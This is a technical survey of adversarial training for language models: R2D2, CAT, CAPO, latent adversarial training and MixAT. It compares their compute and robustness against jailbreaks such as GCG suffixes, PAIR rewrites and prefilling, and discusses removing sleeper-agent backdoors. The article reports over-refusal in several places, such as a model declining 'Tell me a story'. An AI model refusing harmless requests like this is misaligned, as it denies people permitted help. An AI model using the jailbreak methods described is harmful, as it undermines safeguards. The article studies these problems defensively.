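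Weaker attacks are still used early in training. They can suffice there because fine-tuning corrects the result and because ImageNet's usual budget of 4/255 is half that of CIFAR-10, which makes a collapse less likely. Even so, Wang and colleagues used two steps instead of one to pre-train their largest models. They don't explain why, but they may have wanted to avoid the instability seen in Wu and colleagues' runs.

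A rough estimate from the scaling law suggests that switching to a one-step attack would improve robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 little, if at all, even if training never collapsed. The switch would reduce the compute for a TRADES update from 27 forward passes to nine, allowing three times as much training with the same compute. By the scaling law, the extra training would add about 1.2 points of robust accuracy at the scale of the record network. But in Jia and colleagues' comparison on a wide network, FGSM-PGI was 1.6 points less robust than PGD.

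Shorter schedules gave Wong and colleagues much of their speedup, but this approach doesn't transfer well to training on very large datasets. Wang and colleagues found diminishing returns from longer training on ImageNet alone, but no sign of saturation with a billion images. The DataComp run went through its dataset about four times, whereas the default ImageNet schedule repeats every image 200 times. Training on new images keeps improving robustness at this scale, so stopping early loses accuracy that further training could have added.

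## Language models: attacking embeddings instead of words

A pixel value can be any number within a range, so an attacker can follow the gradient in arbitrarily small steps. A language model's input is made of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. There is no token a tenth of the way from "cake" to "bomb", so an attacker who changes the text has to choose among the tokens in the vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, too many to try them all.

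The perturbation budget doesn't carry over to text either. Shifting every pixel in a photograph by up to 8 levels usually leaves its content unchanged. But two prompts can mean the same thing without sharing a word, so no small ε-ball around a prompt contains all the prompts with the same meaning. Replacing one word can also turn a dangerous request into a harmless one.

Most attacks on classifiers are untargeted, but someone attacking a chat model wants a particular harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Such an attack is called a jailbreak, and its success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Three jailbreaks are common in this literature. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) searches for a suffix of mostly meaningless tokens that, when added to the request, makes the model likely to begin a compliant answer. AutoDAN generates jailbreak prompts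 with a genetic algorithm. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target model complies.

### R2D2: training on searched suffixes

The direct equivalent of PGD training is to run such a search before every weight update. *HarmBench* (2024), which introduces a standard test for jailbreaks and defenses, does this with GCG in a method called R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense). One GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights takes 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. R2D2 uses eight attacked prompts in each of 500 updates, so running GCG from scratch for each prompt would take over 1,300 GPU-hours.

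R2D2 avoids most of this by keeping its attacks from one update to the next, an idea its developers credit to free adversarial training. It has a pool of 180 attacked prompts, and before each update it draws eight and improves each with five more GCG steps. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Training Mistral 7B, an open model, took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

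Nearly all of the computation in R2D2-style adversarial training goes into searching for attacks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reports runs on three models with 1.3 to 7.5 billion weights, in which updating the weights took less than 3% of the computation.

GCG, the attack used in training, succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR.

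### FreeLB: perturbing the embeddings

A language model first looks up an embedding for each token, and all later computation uses continuous values. An attacker with access to the weights can therefore perturb the embeddings just as one would perturb pixels. The perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any text, but adversarial training can still use them.

Researchers had been doing this for years before R2D2, with models such as BERT that classify text rather than write it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, took the gradient reuse of free adversarial training and applied it to embeddings. If X is the list of embeddings of a text, each of K steps moves the perturbation along the normalized gradient and clips it to the budget. The weights then change once:

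$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\frac{\tau}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,X+\delta_t,\,y)$$

Like YOPO, FreeLB updates the weights only after computing all K gradients, so no perturbation step uses a gradient computed for slightly older weights. The update is the same as for a batch K times as large in which every text appears with K different perturbations.

FreeLB takes longer than ordinary training. With K = 3, each update takes three forward-backward passes, only one fewer than PGD-3, and the number of epochs stays the same. The "free" part is the additional weight gradients, which require no extra passes.

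Zhu and colleagues also had a different purpose, which was to improve accuracy on unaltered text. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT's average score rose from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa, a larger model, improved from 67.6 to 71.1 on a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. In contrast, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, though the text results come from small perturbations and short fine-tuning runs.

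*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) notes that adversarial training on embeddings had limited success against altered text, which researchers attributed to embedding perturbations being unlike real textual attacks. FreeLB is still used for its original purpose. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used it to stabilize a model that judges logical arguments, but dropped it after switching to a larger model because it multiplied the training time.

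### CAT: a targeted attack on a prompt's embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether chat models trained against embedding attacks would also resist attacks made of tokens. Their method, CAT, replaces R2D2's suffix search with a perturbation of the prompt's own embeddings. For a prompt of n tokens, the attacker may choose any

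$$\delta=(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)\quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta_i\|_2\le\epsilon\ \text{for every } i$$

and the model receives E(vᵢ) + δᵢ in place of E(vᵢ), the embedding of the i-th token. The budget is a fraction of the average length of an embedding, 0.05 for Mistral. The attack takes ten gradient steps, each of which makes a particular harmful answer more probable.

This budget is tiny compared with the distance between words. If two embeddings are equally long and roughly perpendicular, the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length, or 28 times the budget, so CAT's attacker can't turn one word into another. It also can't add tokens, whereas GCG's attacker has full control over its suffix. But CAT's attacker can reach points that don't correspond to any token. Neither set of attacks contains the other, so robustness to one doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

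CAT trains on harmful prompts x, each with a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." It mixes these with ordinary conversations, in which a prompt x_u has the answer y_u. Writing f for the probability that the model gives to an answer, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\tfrac12\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

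The training loss has three terms. The toward loss makes the refusal more likely, the away loss makes the harmful answer less likely, and the utility loss keeps the model from refusing everything. The training data contains seven ordinary conversations for every harmful prompt.

R2D2 has the same three parts but uses a different away loss, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. Its derivative with respect to log p is p/(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, so the push away from the harmful answer weakens as that answer becomes unlikely, whereas in CAT it never weakens. The away loss tended to dominate training, and models with an extreme away loss stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off meant to stop training from pushing the toward or away loss much lower. They also tried R2D2's away loss but found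 no setting that made a model both robust and somewhat useful.

### CAPO: the same attack without ordinary conversations

A second method, CAPO, needs no utility data. It builds on IPO (identity preference optimization), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. With θ₀ for the weights of the original model, CAPO computes

$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)}$$

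and minimizes

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The quantity h measures how much more the trained model favors the refusal under attack than the original model did without an attack. At β = 0.25 the target is h = 2, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should be e² (about 7.4) times as high as in the original model. The loss rises again if h exceeds this target, so it doesn't push the model toward ever stronger refusals. The original model receives only the unperturbed prompt, because attacking it too made training unstable in a related variant.

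Xhonneux and colleagues argue that keeping the trained model close to the original in this way prevents it from refusing everything. That is plausible, but the loss measures closeness only on harmful prompts, so testing is needed to find out how the model responds to harmless ones.

### How much cheaper the embedding attack is

Xhonneux and colleagues compared compute by counting forward and backward passes separately, so one forward-backward pass counts as two. A GCG step in R2D2 computes one gradient and evaluates 513 suffixes. Five steps take 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, for a total of 2,570. CAT and CAPO each take 10 forward and 10 backward passes, for a total of 20.

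| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Total passes | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Seconds per update, one A100 | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

An adversarial example thus takes 128.5 times less computation, and an update is 490 times faster. Dividing R2D2's total by CAPO's gives the paper's headline figure, a 299-fold reduction. CAT attacks only eight prompts per batch, while CAPO attacks all 64, so CAT's reduction should be larger, about 700-fold. CAT's total in the table is slightly off because it was calculated with 54 ordinary conversations per batch. A batch of 64 with eight harmful prompts leaves 56, which gives 237,120 passes and hardly changes the ratio.

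The settings assumed for R2D2 matter far more. Xhonneux and colleagues took 32 attacked prompts per update from its published code and counted 2,000 updates, whereas *HarmBench* lists eight prompts and 500 updates. With the *HarmBench* values, the same formula gives about 10.5 million passes, only 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. The reported training time also suggests a shorter run, since 2,000 updates at 1,568 seconds each would take 871 GPU-hours, not the reported 128.

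The saving looks larger again when measured in time. At 3.2 seconds per update, CAT finishes in 42 minutes on one A100, about 185 times faster than R2D2's 128 GPU-hours. Some of that speedup comes from storing the model's weights in 4 bits and training only LoRA adapters (small matrices added to the frozen weights), rather than from the attack. A later CAT run on Mistral took 15.6 seconds per update, though perhaps on different hardware. It seems safe to claim a saving of between twenty and several hundred times, but not the exact figure of 299.

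### What CAT and CAPO achieve

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small open models on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench rates the quality of a chat model's answers from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless |
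|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% |
| with CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% |
| with CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| with CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% |
| with CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% |
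| with CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 43.2% | 6.27 | 97.5% |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 6.04 | 95% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% |
| with CAT | 5% | 0% | 10% | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% |
| with R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% |

(The paper's table labels Zephyr's CAT row as CAPO, but its text and list of settings say CAT. The 99% can't be exact with 40 requests.)

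Training on embedding perturbations sharply reduced the success rate of GCG's suffix attacks on all five models, although none had been trained on suffixes. The results against PAIR were mixed. On Zephyr, CAT cut PAIR's success rate to 10%, compared with 60% under R2D2, but it made no difference on Phi-3-mini and little on Mistral. PAIR rewrites the whole request, which changes the prompt much more than small shifts in its embeddings do.

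To test whether fine-tuning alone improves robustness, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the IPO loss on unperturbed prompts. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3-mini, a change of one request on each model. CAPO, which adds the attack, lowered it by 52.5 and 25 points respectively, so the perturbations are essential.

### Does resistance to embeddings predict resistance to tokens?

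Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99, with a p-value of 0.0075, between models' losses under the embedding attack and under GCG. They conclude that embedding attacks could replace GCG in both training and testing while using less compute.

The correlation is based on very few models. The paper doesn't state how many, but the correlation and p-value imply four. With four data points and normally distributed errors, the two-sided p-value is exactly 1 − r, so r = 0.9925, which rounds to 0.99, gives p = 0.0075. With five points, the same correlation would have a p-value near 0.001. All of the models are also versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The wider set of such versions ranges from models less robust than the original to highly robust models with no utility. A model that no longer gives sensible answers resists every attack, so one or two of those could produce a near-perfect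 correlation. The result is little evidence that the relationship holds across different models or for attacks like PAIR.

Some evidence suggests why the robustness might transfer. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four very different jailbreaks, including GCG and PAIR, shift a model's internal state in roughly the same direction, from what is typical of harmful prompts toward what is typical of harmless ones. When the researchers undid this shift, the attacks mostly failed. If small embedding perturbations cause the same shift, training against them would also protect against these jailbreaks.

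Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical explanation. They study a simplified transformer without the usual nonlinear steps, which has to infer a linear rule from N examples in its prompt. An attacker alters the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with embedding perturbations of size ε, the expected error under this attack is at most

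$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε in training lowers the first term, so perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input.

The result is suggestive, but the theorem doesn't cover the hardest part of the problem, which is going from vectors to discrete tokens, because the inputs in this model are continuous even before the embedding step. The theorem also gives only an upper bound on the error, and the second term doesn't shrink as ε grows.

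### Refusing harmless requests

The most visible side effect is over-refusal. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2 refused the request "Tell me a story" but would explain how to build a bomb when asked politely. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly short commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse requests based on their grammar as well as their content.

Standard benchmarks such as MMLU miss this because researchers usually run them without a chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Safety tests include the template, which matches the format in which the model learned to refuse. Without the template, R2D2 even appears to improve on Zephyr's MMLU score.

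Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and gave them to the models with the template. The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them and the CAT version of Zephyr 99%. That gap exaggerates how much the two methods differ. On MMLU's 5,700 questions, also asked with the template, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the CAT model 217, while the original Zephyr refused none. Phi-3-mini refused two questions after training with CAPO and 20 after CAT.

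Politely worded harmful requests, with no other attack, also sometimes succeeded against models trained with the new methods. CAT lowered their success rate on Mistral from 42.5% to 15%, but CAPO raised it on Gemma from 5% to 10%, a difference of two requests.

### Later tests of the same methods

Fu and Wang retrained six models with CAT for 60 updates each and measured usefulness by having a language model compare their answers with those of an older model, Davinci003. The win rate corrects for answer length, and 50% means equal quality. Each cell gives the values before and after CAT.

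| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

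CAT improved robustness on every model, this time against PAIR as well. But the models lost much more usefulness than the MMLU scores had suggested. Mistral went from winning nine comparisons in ten to fewer than one in six. These runs used looser cut-offs than the original ones. With the original cut-offs, the win rate was even lower on four of the six models, higher on Llama 3.1 and almost the same on Llama 2.

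Fu and Wang also tested a penalty on the variance of the embedding matrix's singular values, a remedy based on their theorem. In runs with the penalty, Vicuna's win rate rose to 65.1% and Mistral's to 29.1%, with slightly less robustness, but Llama 3.1's fell to 29.7%. The penalty may not have caused the gains, because these runs also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5, which could improve usefulness by itself.

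CAPO's good results turned out to depend on the model. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, retrained both methods and averaged the success rates of GCG, AutoDAN, human-written jailbreaks and plain harmful requests:

| Model | Original | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 10.0% | 44.1% |
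| Llama 2 7B | 11.3% | 10.6% | 0.0% |

After training with CAPO, Mistral still complied with 67.5% of plain harmful requests, down from 80%, so it had not learned to refuse reliably even without an attack. CAPO trains only for a fixed improvement over the original model, and this target may have been too low for Mistral, which refused very little to begin with. Llama 2 already refused most plain harmful requests before training. Afterwards, no attacks on it succeeded, but it answered only 85% of harmless requests.

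Zhang and colleagues also propose WARDEN, which gives more weight to the prompts with the highest adversarial loss. Adding it to CAPO on Mistral cut the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6% and left usefulness about the same. On other models, it brought back over-refusal. Zephyr trained with CAPO and WARDEN answered about half of the harmless requests, and one version of Llama 3 that none of the attacks broke answered 65%.

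### One-step training

CAT and CAPO still take ten attack steps. To test whether one step is enough, as in FGSM training, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma using CAPO with a single step of length ε. GCG's success rate fell by 62.5 points to 7.5%, compared with 17.5% after ten-step training. The difference is four requests out of 40, which is too few to say that one step is better. The one-step model lost slightly more usefulness, with its MMLU score falling by 2.5 points instead of 1.4. By the same formula as before, one-step training takes a quarter of the passes rather than a tenth, because the toward and away losses need their own passes regardless of the number of attack steps.

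Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, had already used one-step embedding attacks to train BERT classifiers to resist misspellings and synonym swaps. They found that one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in over 90% of their dimensions, compared with 50% by chance, and concluded that further steps were redundant. Their method also starts each attack in the direction of the perturbation used for the same text in the previous epoch, much as ATTA does with images. It takes two forward-backward passes per update, like FGSM-RS.

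This comparison can't rule out a collapse, because Yang and colleagues made it on models trained normally or with multi-step attacks. Image networks trained in those ways are also nearly linear, and only one-step training makes them strongly curved. Somewhat better evidence against a collapse comes from one-step training, during which each text's perturbation kept 77% to 97% of its signs from one epoch to the next. The agreement should have been closer to 50% if the gradients had become as erratic as in a collapsed image network.

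Researchers do not appear to have tested language models directly for catastrophic overfitting. Gemma's low success rate under GCG suggests that its one-step run did not collapse, but that is one small model after 360 updates. The risk may be lower than with images because the runs are short, the budgets are small, and training adjusts only adapters on a model that already works. Collapse is still possible, since FGSM training on CIFAR-10 also looked healthy for more than 20 epochs. An easy test would be to train with a single step and regularly measure the loss on held-out prompts under both a one-step and a ten-step embedding attack. A sudden rise in the ten-step loss while the one-step loss fell would indicate catastrophic overfitting.

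## Language models: perturbing hidden layers and mixing attack types

Training a language model on perturbed embeddings protects it well against suffixes of odd tokens, but much less reliably against attacks that rewrite the whole request. Researchers have tried two main ways to address this weakness. Latent adversarial training perturbs deeper layers, where activations depend more on meaning than on wording. MixAT still perturbs the embeddings but often starts from a rewritten request.

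### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training splits a model into two parts. The first, f, contains the layers up to some chosen point, and the second, g, contains the rest. The attacker leaves the input x alone and perturbs the activations f(x):

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

PGD finds δ as it does for pixels. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) studied this untargeted version in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

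Researchers who perturb hidden layers during training don't expect anyone to tamper with the activations of a deployed model. They use the perturbations as a substitute for harmful inputs that the developers didn't anticipate. Deeper layers represent concepts in a compressed form, so a small shift there might trigger a failure that would take a very long search to find with text.

As with embeddings, many of the perturbed activations don't correspond to any real input, so Casper and colleagues clip them to the range of the unperturbed activations in the current minibatch. The perturbation budget is also hard to interpret, because one neuron's activations may vary far more than another's, whereas a shift of 8 levels means the same for every pixel in an image. Rescaling the budget to account for these differences made no clear difference to the results, so they chose both the budget and the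 layer by trial and error. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, layer 4 of 32 worked best.

Attacking a hidden layer can save a little computation, because f(x) doesn't change during the attack and the attack steps can skip the layers before the perturbation. At layer 4 of 32, this saves at most about an eighth of each step. YOPO saves much more because most of its attack steps skip the later layers and run through only the first.

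Casper and colleagues implanted backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, a text classifier and Llama 2, then fine-tuned each model on clean data with either latent or input perturbations. For text, they applied the input perturbations to embeddings. They compared the methods by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary performance and robustness. On ImageNet, latent training improved this area by 68% more than input perturbations did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch in the image. The advantage was 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features and about 1% for the text classifier.

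The results for Llama 2 depended on the fine-tuning data. Latent perturbations removed the backdoors better with one dataset, and embedding perturbations removed the same backdoors better with another. Both methods strengthened a backdoor in some runs. None of these experiments tested jailbreaks.

### Steering the activations toward a harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target. For a prompt with a refusal c and a harmful answer r, the attacker looks for the perturbation that minimizes

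$$-\log P(r\mid f(x)+\delta)\;-\;\log\big(1-P(c\mid f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

Training then minimizes the same loss with c and r swapped, plus a utility loss. The utility loss either trains the model on ordinary conversations, as in CAT, or penalizes changes in its output probabilities on harmless requests. The penalty usually worked better than training on conversations.

The perturbation enters the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once and limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation separately at each layer. In the jailbreak experiments on Llama 2, these were layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They perturb only the prompt's token positions, because the attacker and the model train on different answers.

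They added these perturbations to embedding perturbations and tested the combination on Llama 3 8B:

| Measure | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with both perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling success | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG success | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot success | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
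| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. The many-shot attack here also included a GCG suffix.

The table doesn't show how much the latent perturbations contributed, because the last column combines them with embedding perturbations. On Llama 2, Sheshadri and colleagues also trained with embedding perturbations alone, and no attack then succeeded more than 4.3% of the time. Adding latent perturbations gave the best average robustness, but there was little room for improvement, and the MT-Bench score fell from 0.622 to 0.586 on a scale of 0 to 1.

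Untargeted perturbations gave much weaker protection than targeted ones against GCG and prefilling attacks, and about the same or slightly weaker protection against the others, but they did less harm to general performance.

The absolute success rates depend heavily on which grader is used. With the automatic grader from *HarmBench*, PAIR's success rate on the original Llama 3 was 54.0% instead of 8.9%, but the ranking of the training methods stayed similar.

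Training with both perturbations took nine times as many passes as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore took about 700 times as many passes as training with both perturbations, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours. Comparing passes can exaggerate the time saved because GCG's forward passes, which run in large batches and need no gradients, probably take less time each.

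### Removing backdoors and dangerous knowledge

The same method can target other unwanted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues took five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a secret keyword appeared in the prompt. They fine-tuned the models to prefer harmless answers, without using the keyword, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. For one model, the score with the keyword present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and to +2.7 with latent perturbations. The improvement was large for all five models, and MMLU scores fell by one point or less in nine of ten comparisons.

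The experiment only partly supports Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that this solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a model behaves well until it meets a hidden trigger. The developers didn't know the trigger, but they knew roughly what the bad behavior looked like and could use harmful text as the target. They would have no suitable target for a backdoor that causes something unexpected, such as subtly faulty code.

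They also tried to make Zephyr 7B forget potentially dangerous biology. A standard unlearning method lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding latent perturbations lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. But much of the knowledge remained. After at most 20 training steps on the same two examples, accuracy rose to 63.0% for the model unlearned with the standard method and 55.4% for the one unlearned with latent perturbations added. Across all the experiments on unlearning dangerous knowledge, this brief retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when unlearning had not used latent perturbations and 59.9% when it had.

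Latent training is difficult to set up because the results depend on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. *MixAT* (2025) reports that a retrained Llama 3 was less robust than the version Sheshadri and colleagues released. At least one of seven attacks succeeded on 67.5% of requests to the retrained model, compared with 40% for the released one.

### MixAT: perturbing a paraphrase

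MixAT's developers argue that embedding perturbations stay too close to the original request. If R(x) is the set of rewritten versions of a request x, their attacker may choose any embedding sequence in

$$\mathcal N(x)=\{\,x'+\delta\;:\;x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

The rewritten requests come from PAP, an attack that uses a language model to rephrase a request with one of 40 persuasion strategies. MixAT starts from such a paraphrase for half of the minibatches and from the original request for the other half. In both cases, it then perturbs the embeddings as CAT does. The paraphrases cost less than a dollar per training run.

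The next table compares MixAT with the two methods it combines. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeded. The last column uses XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that overcautious models tend to refuse.

| Model | Training | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
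| | Paraphrases only | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| | MixAT | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 70.0% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | Paraphrases only | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| | MixAT | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | CAT | 72.5% | 5.0% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| | Paraphrases only | 50.0% | 67.5% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CAT | 65.0% | 12.5% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
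| | Paraphrases only | 92.5% | 80.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% |
| | MixAT | 2.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

(The paper's text gives 12.5% instead of 15.0% for MixAT on Zephyr under any attack.)

CAT stopped most suffixes but left the models vulnerable to rewritten requests, while training on paraphrases alone didn't protect them against suffixes. The perturbations used in CAT evidently don't cover the changes that paraphrasing makes to a model's input. MixAT starts from a paraphrase and uses gradient search to find perturbations around it. However, PAIR resembles MixAT's training attack, so robustness to PAIR doesn't show that MixAT will stop a very different attack.

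Combining the attacks in one example seems to work better than alternating between them. A variant that trained on paraphrases and embedding perturbations in separate minibatches had any-attack rates of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3, which is three and five more requests than MixAT. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. Computing them all once, against the original model, raised the rate on Llama 3 from 25% to 52.5%.

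MixAT's weakness is over-refusal. On three of the four models, it refused more than half of the XSTest requests, and on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 14B it refused more than CAT did. The developers claim that MixAT has the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but the knowledge tests that support this claim, such as MMLU, barely measure refusals. One possible remedy that needs no retraining is to scale down the LoRA adapters that store MixAT's changes. On Zephyr, multiplying these by a number between 0.5 and 1 kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

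On Zephyr, MixAT took 4 hours on two A100s, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes for CAT. MixAT was faster only because it made 300 weight updates instead of 760, and each update took about 1.5 times as long as CAT's. CAT's 13.3 GPU-hours are far more than the 42 minutes that its developers' own figures imply, which reduces its advantage over R2D2's 128 GPU-hours to about tenfold.

Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of MixAT's training examples lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 22.5% to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as long.

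### Training on short suffixes

Searching for an adversarial suffix takes longer when the suffix is longer. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short suffixes is enough to defend against long ones. According to their theory, to resist suffixes of length M, a defender needs training suffixes whose length grows only with √M. If an attacker made the suffix four times as long, the defender would need training suffixes only twice as long.

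They proved this for the simplified transformer that Fu and Wang later adapted, a single attention layer that infers a linear rule from N examples in its prompt. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift each of their inputs by up to ε. With Λ for the covariance matrix of the inputs and I for the identity matrix, the model's weights after training are

$$\big(\Gamma\Lambda+\epsilon^2\psi(M_{\text{train}})\,I\big)^{-1}\Lambda,\qquad \psi(M)=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}$$

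where Γ is close to Λ for long prompts and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Training on longer suffixes increases ψ and so shrinks the weights, much as a penalty on large weights does in ordinary regression.

The square root comes from how the weights enter the error. An attack of length M_test adds an error proportional to ψ(M_test) and to the square of the weights. When the ψ term dominates, the weights are proportional to 1/ψ(M_train), so the added error grows as

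$$\frac{\psi(M_{\text{test}})}{\psi(M_{\text{train}})^2}\;\approx\; N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}$$

up to factors that don't depend on the lengths. The full bound on the error is O(d) + O(d²/N) plus a term of this form, where d is the number of input dimensions. To keep that term constant, M_train has to grow only as fast as √M_test.

The proof assumes that the suffix is at most about as long as the original prompt and that ε is about √d. It also assumes that training starts from a particular point, runs for an unlimited time, and minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

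Even under these assumptions, the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model. The bound is always at least 2Tr(Λ), whereas a model that predicts zero for every prompt has an error of only ½Tr(Λ) under any attack. The theorem describes only how the two lengths trade off in one part of the error.

Experiments on real models give more direct evidence. Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of every suffix attack by at least 30%, even at 120 tokens. Training Vicuna this way took 13.8 hours, about a third less than the 20.4 hours for 50-token suffixes.

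For GCG, the success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train on all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the general idea but not the square root specifically, because longer attacks and shorter training suffixes would also produce a correlation with M_test/M_train. Fitting the exponent to the data would be a better test. For other suffix attacks, the correlation was often weak. In some cases this was because almost no attacks succeeded, but on Llama 3, GCQ's success rate did not correlate with the ratio.

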